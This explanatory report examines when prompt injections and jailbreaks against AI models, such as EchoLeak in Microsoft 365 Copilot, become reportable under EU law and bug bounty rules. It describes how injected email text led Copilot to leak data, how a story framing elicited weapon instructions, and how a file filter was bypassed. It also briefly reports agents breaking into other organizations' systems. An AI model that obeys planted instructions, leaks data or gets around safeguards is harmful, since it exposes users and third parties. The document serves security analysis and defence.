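# When Prompt Injections and Jailbreaks Become Reportable Security Incidents

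## What prompt injections, jailbreaks and reportable incidents are

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are two ways of making an AI system misbehave through its input. Both work on systems built around a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives (its prompt). The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or access to a server. Well-chosen words in an email, web page or chat are often enough.

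Suppose an accountant asks an AI assistant that can read and send email to summarize the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains a passage asking the assistant to send a client's tax file to an outside address. The assistant finds the file and sends it. In a second case, a person asks a public chatbot how to make a weapon, a question its developer trained it to refuse. After a few failed attempts, the person presents the question as part of a story, and the chatbot gives the instructions.

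In both cases, someone deliberately made the model do something its developer had tried to prevent, so both are failures of model behavior and security events of some kind. But a confidential file has left the accounting firm, while the chatbot's developer has lost no data, and perhaps nobody will act on the instructions. Separate rules cover network security, personal data, digital products and AI, and they differ in what an organization must report. Whether either case is reportable therefore depends on what happened and to whom.

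### Who attacks whom

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions that its operator or user did not intend, by placing them in its input. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. (Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, takes care to add that other people had found the flaw.)

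In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Willison's stock example is a translation app. The developer writes an instruction to translate text into French, and the app adds the user's input after it. If the user types a new instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, the app may well follow that instead. This harms nobody, but the user has overridden the developer's instruction.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. The attacker may have no access to the system, and the victim is often the user. In a July 2025 account of its defenses, Microsoft describes the attacker as slipping instructions into an exchange between the victim and the model, sometimes in text the victim cannot see. The victim can also be an organization. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it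 may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it.

The mechanism can work without an attacker. *Prompt injection*, a collected series of posts (Willison, 2025), describes a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of Willison's own software. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The release notes contained a sample prompt about pretending to be one, and the model followed that prompt after the search step retrieved the passage as the closest match.

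A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, so that it produces what its developer meant to block. Some safeguards come from the model's training. Others are safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. The attacker is normally the user, and any victim is usually a third party who never used the system.

Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, argued for keeping the two terms apart. The test for prompt injection is whether someone has joined trusted text (the developer's instructions) to untrusted text (anything from outside). Willison thought the distinction mattered because the stakes differ. A jailbreak usually led to an embarrassing screenshot, whereas an injection attacks an application and can do as much damage as the application's capabilities allow.

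There was also a practical reason to keep the two terms separate. A company that buys a filter trained on jailbreaks may block a plea for a napalm recipe but let through a polite request to forward the latest sales figures. That request is an attack only because of who wrote it and which mailbox the assistant can open. Willison also worried that people who dislike censored models would dismiss prompt injection as another argument about censorship, when the danger was that a stranger could collect their password-reset emails.

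The definitions have held up better than the ranking of risks. In March 2024, Willison knew of no real crime that a jailbreak had made possible. Since then, intruders have used a jailbroken model for espionage, and others have bypassed filters to make abusive images.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap a good deal in practice, as Willison concedes. Developers put many safety rules into the instructions that precede the user's text, so a user who overrides those instructions has used an injection to carry out a jailbreak. Jailbreaking techniques can also help injections succeed by defeating the AI filters meant to catch them. OWASP, a security community that keeps a widely used list of risks in language model applications, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Physea Labs' *What is an LLM jailbreak* (2026). Specialists have changed their minds about how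 to distinguish the two. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how a discussion on X involving Willison led to one such change.

In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers found that it would swear on command, according to The Economist, as quoted by Willison (2025). This was direct prompt injection if the customers overrode DPD's own instructions against swearing, or a jailbreak if they got past model training that should have prevented it. An outsider cannot tell which it was, but the distinction hardly matters for reporting because the effect either way was some rude messages and a chatbot out of service.

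### Why models mix up instructions and data

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because the two look alike, but in a post for the NCSC, David C warns against taking the comparison too far. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a carelessly written website builds its query by pasting in what a visitor typed, the visitor can enter SQL that the database runs as a command instead of treating as a value. In bad cases, the visitor can then read or change the entire database.

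Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's text separately, so the database engine treats that text as a value whatever it contains. This works because the engine already distinguishes commands from values.

A language model has no such difference to enforce. The developer's instructions, the accountant's request and the stranger's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words, stored as numbers), from which it computes a likely next token. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone who lacks them manages to exploit. Here, the stranger had no right to open the client's file but could exploit the assistant's access to it.

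Developers can partly defend against these attacks by training models to prioritize the developer's instructions, marking outside text as data, and running detectors over the input. But an attacker can keep trying. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and 12 co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a paper, which Willison summarizes, on attacking 12 such defenses against injections and jailbreaks. Most of the defenses had been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attackers who could adapt to the defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and a group of 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes beat all 12. The same month Dane Stuckey, then OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

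In June 2026 Willison described research on "role confusion". The researchers found that changing a passage's style, without changing its meaning for a human reader, can change whom the model attributes it to. That is roughly what one would expect if the model infers the boundary between instructions and data from the text and the software does not enforce it.

When someone reports a software flaw, the vendor usually fixes it, which closes the matter. With prompt injection, the vendor can block a particular route. Microsoft describes doing this after a researcher showed that Copilot could leak data through the address of an image, but the model still tended to follow planted text. So a report about a prompt injection is nearly always about what the attacker could reach or send, and the underlying weakness remains in every product of the kind.

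### Flaws, incidents and hazards

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Exploitation is the actual use of the flaw. Many recognized vulnerabilities have an identifier in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list.

Models readily follow planted text, but Microsoft treats a successful injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as exfiltration (moving data out of its owner's control without permission) or actions the user never intended. The company reasons that any text in a model's input is there to influence the output, and much of that influence is harmless.

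A demonstration can prove that exploitation is possible even when there is no victim. In a 2025 test on a prepared case, the security firm Invariant Labs put instructions into a public post on the code-sharing site GitHub. An AI assistant that read the post then copied descriptions of private projects into a public one. Willison's talk lists 14 products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025, in which people had reported one common kind of data leak through prompt injection. The list shows that the flaw is common, but not how often anyone has used it in the wild, meaning against real users or systems.

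The European Union's general cybersecurity law, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as NIS2, defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of services that network and information systems provide. A flaw alone does not meet this definition, but the accountant's case does as soon as the file goes out, because the file is no longer confidential. If a mail filter had stopped the message, the firm would have had what NIS2 calls a near miss, an event that could have compromised the data but did not.

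The chatbot's case fits poorly as a security incident because nobody saw data they had no right to see, and the service ran as usual for everyone else. One could reasonably argue that giving forbidden answers compromises the service's integrity, but that would make every successful jailbreak a security incident, even one that only produces a rude poem.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, starts from harm instead. In its definition, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out, an AI incident is an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a harm of one of these kinds:

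- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such an incident. (The EU AI Act has its own term, serious incident, for an AI incident or malfunction that leads to one of four listed kinds of harm.)

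These definitions nearly reverse how the two examples are classified. The chatbot's weapon instructions are an AI hazard if they could plausibly help someone cause an injury, and they become an AI incident once someone acts on them and people get hurt. The leaked tax file is probably an AI incident if it holds personal data, because the leak would then probably breach laws that protect a fundamental right. A leaked price list would have to count as harm to property, which is hard to argue unless somebody can show a loss.

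The OECD's definition of a hazard also covers lasting conditions, because a "circumstance" can last. A hospital's AI assistant that can change prescriptions and reads outside email might be a hazard for as long as it runs, even before anyone sends it anything.

### Security and safety

These definitions build on an older division between security and safety. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a study of incident reports for AI agents, describes security as protecting the AI system from malicious outsiders and safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system. A typical security report has an attacker, a flaw and a victim who runs the system, and fixing the flaw lowers the risk. A safety report typically begins with harm to someone outside, such as a biased decision or a false statement, and may involve no attacker.

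A jailbroken chatbot raises both security and safety concerns. A malicious user defeating the system's defenses sounds like a security problem, but the people at risk are outsiders, which makes it a safety problem too.

AI agents make the division even harder to maintain. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending mail or running code. In an example from Microsoft, an injected instruction makes an assistant send the user's colleagues phishing links, which are meant to trick people into giving away information such as passwords. The messages pass the standard checks for forged senders because they come from the user's real account. For the user, this is a security failure, because a stranger has taken control of a tool with the user's privileges. The colleagues, however, are outsiders endangered by an AI system.

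AI agents can also break into systems without anyone hijacking them. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent cases of this at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which agents went beyond their intended limits and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. This is a safety failure to the AI company, but it looks like any other break-in to the system's owner.

So a single failure can belong to both security and safety and involve several parties, each with its own duties. It is more useful to look for the four events that start a duty, because sorting cases by field and then looking up the matching law will not work well.

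### The four events that can start a duty to report

A compromise is the most familiar kind of incident. Someone has gained access to data or a service without permission, or has changed or disabled it. No proof of harm is needed. The accountant's firm has had a compromise, and the organization whose data or service was affected will usually be the one with something to report. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a guide to which AI systems can leak data in this way: they have access to private data, read content from untrusted sources, and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of leak, but not every compromise, because an agent that can delete files can do damage without sending anything out.

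An exploited flaw can also be reportable. A product's maker must report that a malicious actor is using a vulnerability in it, even though the maker may have lost nothing. If the accountant's assistant is a commercial product, the same theft could require the firm to report the stolen data and the vendor to report the flaw. A researcher's demonstration would not trigger this duty, however alarming it is.

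The third is harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. The cause of the failure matters less here, and a duty of this sort can cover accidents as well as attacks. But the AI system must be shown to have led to the harm. That can be difficult with a jailbreak, because a person nearly always has to decide to act on the chatbot's answer before any harm occurs, and that person might have found the same instructions in a library.

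The last event is a dangerous capability becoming available to people who should not have it, even if no data has leaked and no one has been hurt. The concern is greatest with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited outputs. But in June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a jailbreak that the company described as potentially narrow and not universal (Willison, 2026). The date of this kind of event is also the hardest to determine, because a capability might count as available when one person finds the technique, when that person publishes it, or only when the developer confirms that it works. A reporting deadline has to start from one of these points.

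## EchoLeak and the duty to report leaked data

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Anyone able to email an employee could have used it to steal what Copilot could read on that employee's behalf. Microsoft finished fixing it in May 2025, and nobody has publicly reported an attack that used it. The flaw was serious, but apparently no company had a leak to report, which makes EchoLeak a good case for working out what turns a prompt injection into a reportable breach.

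### What an attacker could have taken

Researchers at Aim Labs, then part of Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. The head of the team, Ravia (2025), gives the team's account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

Copilot answers a question by searching the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant material and adding what it finds to the model's prompt. An outsider who cannot query a company's Copilot can still email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email when the employee asks about something else. In EchoLeak, such an email contained instructions for the model. Copilot followed them and put confidential details into its answer, formatted so that the software displaying the answer sent those details to an outside server.

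An ordinary question to Copilot was enough to trigger the attack. The discoverers called the flaw "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on a link. They knew of no setting an administrator could have changed to prevent the attack, and nothing a careful employee could have done differently.

An attacker could have obtained anything in the model's context, the text it was working from at that moment. According to Ravia, this included the whole chat history, any documents and messages Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organization. A single answer would probably have leaked a few documents rather than the company's whole archive, but the attacker could have obtained more each time the user asked another question.

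Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already known from other products. Its discoverers make a narrower claim to a first. They say earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could extract only limited data.

Microsoft's entry for the flaw, as reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates it 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale for the severity of software flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a second score of 7.5 (high). Even the lower score describes an attack that is easy to carry out over a network, with no account and no action by the user. Both scores measure how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, so a flaw can score 9.3 without having harmed anyone.

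Microsoft took about four months to repair the flaw. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first partial fixes to April 2025 and the full fix to May. On June 11, Microsoft published the CVE entry and Aim Labs published its research. Customers had no update to install, because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers. The flaw's record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service". Microsoft's entry states that the CVE's only purpose is to provide further transparency. Customers also didn't need to do anything about another Copilot flaw that could disclose information, described in Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. By the time customers read such an entry, the vendor has already dealt with the flaw, and they can only ask whether anyone used it against them before then.

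### A flaw with no known victim

Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak. The exploitation field in its entry for the vulnerability reads "No", and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports the same statement. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* states in its headline that there was no data breach.

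The published versions of this assurance differ in strength. Reddy and Gujral write that there was no evidence of exploitation in the wild, which describes the result of a search. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, a stronger claim that holds only if Microsoft's records were good enough to rule out an attack. Microsoft ran the service, so it was better placed to look than anyone else. There is no particular reason to doubt its answer, but customers had to take it on trust.

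Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". This is true only in a limited sense, because the only known use of the flaw is its discoverers' demonstration, which worked on a real product.

EchoLeak was clearly a vulnerability, including by Microsoft's criteria, because it let an outsider extract confidential data. But a reportable breach requires more than a vulnerability. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security "leading to" the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or unauthorized access to it. If nobody exploited EchoLeak, it led to none of these, and it wasn't an incident under NIS2 either, because no data or service was compromised. The duty to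 report exploited flaws under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would also not have applied.

Between January and May 2025, Copilot's customers faced a risk they didn't know about, and they would have had no breach to report even if they had known.

### The same flaw used against an insurer

Suppose a criminal had found EchoLeak before Aim Labs did. Over several weeks, the criminal's emails to an insurance company in the EU cause Copilot to leak the contents of 3,000 customer files. The files contain names, addresses and bank details, and for injury claims, medical reports.

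Under the GDPR, the insurer is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the personal data. Microsoft would normally be its processor, a party that handles the data on the controller's behalf. Controllers and processors have different duties.

The theft is a personal data breach, even though no one broke into an account. The claims handler whose Copilot leaked the files was allowed to open them, and Copilot read them with the handler's permissions, but the criminal had no right to receive them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) count disclosure to an unauthorized recipient as unauthorized processing. They would class this theft as a confidentiality breach, as opposed to one that alters data or makes it unavailable.

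What the insurer must do next depends on the risk to the people in the files:

- If the breach is unlikely to put their rights and freedoms at risk, the insurer only has to document it internally.
- Otherwise, Article 33 requires it to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. A later notification must give reasons for the delay.
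- If the breach is likely to bring a high risk, Article 34 also requires the insurer to tell the people themselves without undue delay.

The harms that count include identity theft, fraud, financial loss, discrimination and damage to reputation. The insurer could hardly deny a high risk if a criminal had its customers' bank details and medical reports. It would have to notify the authority and write to its 3,000 customers. Article 34 makes an exception for data that the thief cannot read, such as encrypted data. That exception would not apply here, because Copilot has to read a file's text to use it, and the text leaked in its answer is readable too.

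The notification to the authority must describe the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the insurer's response, and name someone who can answer questions. Where possible, it must also give the approximate number of people and records affected. The insurer can send this information in phases. If the insurer fails to notify the authority, the authority can fine it up to 10 million euros or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, and can penalize poor security as a separate infringement.

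If Microsoft, as processor, learns of the breach, it must tell the insurer without undue delay. The GDPR sets no deadline in hours, and Microsoft doesn't have to assess the risk first. If the same attack hits many customers, Microsoft must give each of them the details. A contract may allow Microsoft to file the notification for the insurer, but the insurer remains legally responsible for it.

The insurer is better placed than Microsoft to carry out the main duties, though it may seem unfair that they fall on the insurer when only Microsoft could repair the flaw. If the discoverers are right, no setting would have let the insurer prevent the attack, short of not using Copilot. But the insurer knows who the 3,000 people are, what their files contain and how to reach them, while Microsoft may know little more than that data has left an account. The EDPB similarly notes that when data is destroyed,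 the processor may not know whether the controller still has a copy, which could determine whether there is anything to report.

None of these rules depends on how the model behaved. If the claims handler had sent the 3,000 files to a wrong email address, with no AI involved, the insurer would have had the same duties, because the definition of a breach covers accidents as well as theft. If Copilot had obeyed the criminal in the same way but sent out an unpublished price list, the insurer would have suffered a serious loss but not a personal data breach. An assistant that deleted customer files could cause a reportable breach without any leak, if customers suffered because their records were gone.

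The model's behavior matters later, when an authority assesses whether the insurer's security was adequate. The authority will ask why an assistant that reads email from strangers also had access to medical reports.

### Significant incidents under NIS2

Article 23 of NIS2 sets a separate reporting duty for organizations in listed sectors, such as energy, health, banking and digital infrastructure. Insurance isn't on the list. Insurers instead report major IT incidents to their financial supervisor under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has a similar series of deadlines. To see how NIS2 works, suppose the criminal had stolen the records of 3,000 patients from a large hospital group.

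The hospital group has to report an incident only if it is significant. Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the organization's services or financial loss to the organization. It is also significant if it has caused, or could cause, considerable material or non-material damage to other people or organizations.

In this example the hospitals go on treating patients as usual, so there is no disruption. Although Article 23 refers to a significant impact on the provision of services, damage to others counts by itself, and a thief who holds medical records could do considerable damage to the patients. The words "could affect" also mean that the hospital group cannot wait to see whether anyone misuses the records, so it would be safest to report.

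The report goes to the national computer security incident response team or another authority that the country has chosen, in stages:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the significant incident, which indicates whether the hospital group suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, with a first assessment of severity and impact
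- a final report within a month of that notification, with a detailed description, the likely cause and the measures taken

The authority can ask for updates in between. If the incident is ongoing when the final report is due, the hospital group sends a progress report instead, then the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

The 24-hour warning requires very little information, so the hospital group could send it before anybody understood that an AI system was involved. Prompt injection would normally come up only in the later reports, as a cause. As with the GDPR, the duty to report arises from what happened to the data and the people it concerns.

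The hospital group would also have to notify the data protection authority under the GDPR, so it would report the same theft under two laws with different tests. The insurer would also have to report under the GDPR. DORA applies to it instead of NIS2, and requires a report if the incident counts as major. Microsoft might have to report too, because NIS2 covers cloud providers.

### Plans to relax the rules

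To reduce this duplication, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, in November 2025. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six reporting regimes that the package would affect, including the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act. Organizations would report once, through a single European entry point that would forward the report to every authority entitled to it.

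The Commission proposes to extend the deadline for reporting personal data breaches from 72 to 96 hours. It would also raise the threshold for notifying the authority to "high risk", as Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* explains. The proposal would keep NIS2's duty to notify and the information required, and change only how reports are submitted, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

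The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions, supported both the longer deadline and the higher threshold in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. In June, the EDPB published a draft common notification form for comment.

On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on their negotiating position, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The position keeps the 96-hour deadline and revisits which breaches organizations must report, according to DiarioSabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). But the member states rejected the single European entry point. They want one in each country, with an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

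None of this is law yet. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the European Parliament had not settled its position by October 22, and negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it does. In early November, DiarioSabemos stressed that no obligation had changed. An organization that discovers a breach still has 72 hours to report it.

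The Commission's version would give the insurer one more day to report but change little else, because the insurer's breach is high-risk by any reading. It would matter more for a milder leak. If Copilot had leaked 3,000 names and work email addresses, the insurer might have to notify the authority today but not under the new threshold. Authorities would then hear mostly about breaches serious enough that the people affected must also be told. This would save a lot of paperwork, but it would also hide smaller leaks through AI assistants from regulators, who might otherwise notice that several companies had lost data in the same way.

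### When an organization becomes aware of a leak

Both the GDPR and NIS2 count their deadlines from when the organization becomes aware of the incident. With a leak like EchoLeak, noticing it could take a long time. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image. The attack could also keep Copilot from citing the email that had influenced its answer.

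The attack also leaves none of the usual signs of a break-in, such as a guessed password, malware or a login from an unusual country. The claims handler's account opens files the handler is allowed to open, during working hours, through a program the company bought for this purpose.

An assistant can still leave traces. The mail system has a record of the stranger's email. The assistant's log may show the employee's question, the answer and the documents the assistant retrieved. Network logs may show a request to an outside server, but if that request went through the vendor's systems, the vendor may hold the only record of it. Each entry looks ordinary by itself, so an investigator would have to notice that one answer drew on both a stranger's email and a confidential file, and that a request to an unfamiliar server immediately followed.

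The EDPB similarly recommends tools that correlate log data to raise alerts. It carried this advice over from 2018 guidelines, written long before companies had assistants like Copilot. How well the advice works for such assistants depends on what the logs contain. If a log lists the files Copilot opened but not the text of its answers, it shows only that Copilot read a claims file, which it may do hundreds of times a day.

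The EDPB considers a controller aware of a breach once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first alert, the controller may investigate briefly before the 72 hours start. But it must start investigating promptly, and if it delays and a breach turns out to have occurred, the authority may treat the delay as a failure to notify.

Suppose a customer phones the insurer on a Monday to report that someone who knew the details of their injury claim tried to defraud them. The call alerts the insurer to a possible breach, but it isn't aware of one yet, because the details could have come from the customer's doctor or lawyer. Its staff start searching that afternoon. At noon on Wednesday, they find several Copilot answers with claim details embedded in a URL pointing to an unknown server. The insurer is now aware of a breach and has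 until noon on Saturday to notify the authority.

By then the insurer may not know whether the criminal has 300 files or 3,000, but it should still send what it knows and add the numbers later. Wyrick Robbins warns in *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines on examples* that companies probably cannot gain time by completing their risk assessment first.

Microsoft might also discover the theft first, since it runs the service and could search for the same pattern across all its customers. In that case, the insurer would in principle become aware when Microsoft told it. If a vendor spent three weeks on a perfect analysis before telling its customers, their deadlines would not start until then, but the people in the files would go three weeks without a warning. This is one reason the EDPB wants processors to report promptly and in phases.

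A general announcement is harder to classify. On June 11, 2025, every organization that used Copilot could read that it had probably been at risk for months. The EDPB expects a controller to follow up a report of a potential breach, even one from the press. But EchoLeak's publication disclosed a flaw, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited it. A customer who accepted that assurance without investigating further probably acted reasonably. If Microsoft had said it didn't know whether anyone had exploited the flaw, a company with medical files that Copilot could access would have had good reason to check its logs.

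If the logs are missing or inconclusive, the insurer may never become aware of a breach, because it must first establish with reasonable certainty that someone else obtained the data. This differs from the EDPB's example of a lost USB stick with unencrypted personal data. There, the controller often cannot tell whether anyone has read the data, but must notify anyway because it has lost the stick and with it access to the data. In the Copilot case, the criminal receives a copy and the insurer keeps its files, so the insurer hasn't lost access to any data.

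A company that keeps poor records may therefore have fewer breaches to report than one with good records. To prevent this, the GDPR requires measures that can establish immediately whether a breach has taken place. An authority can penalize a company that lacks them, even if the company never knew about the leak. But the authority has to hear about the leak first, and if the stolen data never turns up in a fraud or a ransom demand, the criminal may be the only one who knows about it.

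## Copilot findings that Microsoft did not accept as vulnerabilities

In January 2026 John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, published four findings about Microsoft Copilot and called them vulnerabilities. According to the blog HackingPassion, Microsoft had already closed the cases, saying the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". A vendor that rejects a report usually publishes nothing about it, so customers and authorities hear of the finding only if the researcher goes public, as Russell did.

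The security company TecnetOne describes the findings under three headings (Russell apparently reached four by counting direct and indirect injection separately):

- Prompt injection could make Copilot reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation.
- A user could get a forbidden type of file past Copilot's upload filter by encoding it as text, then rebuild the file inside the session.
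- A user could run commands in Copilot's sandbox, a sealed-off Linux environment.

### Whether the findings crossed a security boundary

Microsoft judged the reports against its bug bar, a published list of what counts as a vulnerability and how severe each kind is. According to TecnetOne, the company concluded that the behaviors did not cross any security boundary it had defined. Their effects stayed within the user's own session, and nobody gained new privileges or access to other people's data.

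A security boundary is a separation that software has to enforce, such as the one between two customers' mailboxes. A sandbox enforces one by letting code run without touching anything outside it. In the sandbox finding, Russell's commands would have crossed a boundary if they had reached Microsoft's servers or another customer's session, but the sandbox was working as intended as long as they stayed inside it.

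Microsoft's bug bar for AI systems applies the same idea to prompt injection. Microsoft rates an injection critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something first, the rating drops to important. When an attack extracts text from the model's input, the rating depends on whose text it is. Microsoft rates extracting another user's confidential input as important, but extracting a system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability."

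OWASP takes a similar but less absolute view of system prompts. As TecnetOne summarizes it, exposing the prompt is not a vulnerability in itself, but it becomes a risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or the developer relies on it to enforce security rules. An attacker can infer many of the rules anyway by talking to the assistant. On this view, putting a password in a system prompt is a mistake even if no one extracts it.

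Russell's main counterargument was that Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs, so the problem lay in how Microsoft checked its inputs and was not an unavoidable limitation of language models. This is a fair answer to the experts who had defended Copilot on the grounds that no model reliably separates instructions from data. But Microsoft's reported reasons don't depend on that defense, because whether a flaw can be fixed is a separate question from whether it endangers anyone. EchoLeak exploited the same limitation, and Microsoft rated it critical because a stranger could use it to steal an employee's data.

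Microsoft's decision looks right for the system prompt and the sandbox, at least as TecnetOne describes them. The upload filter is a harder case. If a law firm relies on the filter to stop its staff from giving Copilot certain kinds of file, an employee who gets around it has defeated one of the firm's controls. But no other user has lost data, so by Microsoft's test the bypass isn't a vulnerability. Microsoft could reply that it never offered the filter as a security control. That may well be true, but customers can't easily tell which of Copilot's restrictions the company regards as security boundaries.

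The test also covers only one finding at a time, but attackers can combine several. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports on CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that let Copilot leak sensitive data. The security firm Varonis discovered the chain, and Microsoft gave it a CVE and fixed it on its own servers. It is hard to know whether Microsoft would have accepted each flaw if it had been reported separately.

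Varonis had also found Reprompt, which Microsoft patched in the same month as the dispute with Russell. According to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), attackers needed only a single link to hijack someone's Copilot session and extract data from it. The case was easy to classify because the victim was someone other than the attacker.

### Which prompt injections earn a bounty

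A bug bounty is a reward that a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws privately. A company may pay nothing for a finding even if it is a vulnerability. Microsoft, for example, pays $0 for Copilot flaws it rates as low severity.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers between $250 and $30,000, but excludes injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker and attempts to leak the system prompt. Microsoft last substantively changed these exclusions in September 2025, so Russell's system prompt finding was probably ineligible months before the dispute.

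Microsoft gives its highest award for conventional flaws such as code injection. It pays at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection. A researcher whose injection leaks data might get up to $12,000 under information disclosure, because Microsoft pays the highest award a finding qualifies for.

Microsoft ran a separate program for the office version of Copilot, where Aim Labs found EchoLeak, from February 17 to March 18, 2026. It was open only to participants in a live hacking event. Anyone who finds a similar flaw now can still report it but will not be paid through that program.

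Google also considers whether an attack has a victim. In October 2025, it moved AI flaws from its product abuse program to a dedicated one. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says the change gave researchers more clarity about scope and rewards. News reports differ on whether prompt injections qualify under the new rules. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists them among the exclusions, while heise online's *Google* reports that an injection qualifies if the victim cannot see it and it changes the state of the victim's account.

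This is probably because Google excludes injections that only affect what the model writes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists four categories of prompt attack in Google's rules, three of them eligible, and notes that reports of content violations go elsewhere. The top reward also depends on the quality of the report. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum at $30,000 for outstanding reports.

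Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* were closer to OWASP's position on leaked system prompts than to Microsoft's. A leak was eligible only if the prompt contained sensitive information.

OpenAI has two public programs, one for security and one for safety. It launched the safety program in March 2026 for problems that pose a real risk of abuse even if they "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026). The safety program covers attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive data or do something harmful. Staff from both programs sort the reports and can transfer them between the two, so a researcher who picks the wrong one should not lose much.

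OpenAI also requires the attack to work at least half the time. Language models can respond differently to the same input, and a company can't investigate every odd answer that somebody got once. But a less reliable attack can still affect many people. If an attacker emails a prompt injection to a thousand people whose agents read their mail, and it works one time in five, about 200 agents will follow the injected instructions. That attack would be ineligible under this heading, although OpenAI considers some other flaws case by case.

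GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has perhaps the clearest rule. GitHub knows that planted text can influence its own Copilot, a coding assistant, and does not pay for reports that only demonstrate this. A report may be eligible for payment if it shows a concrete result, such as one customer's data reaching another.

### Where reports of jailbreaks go

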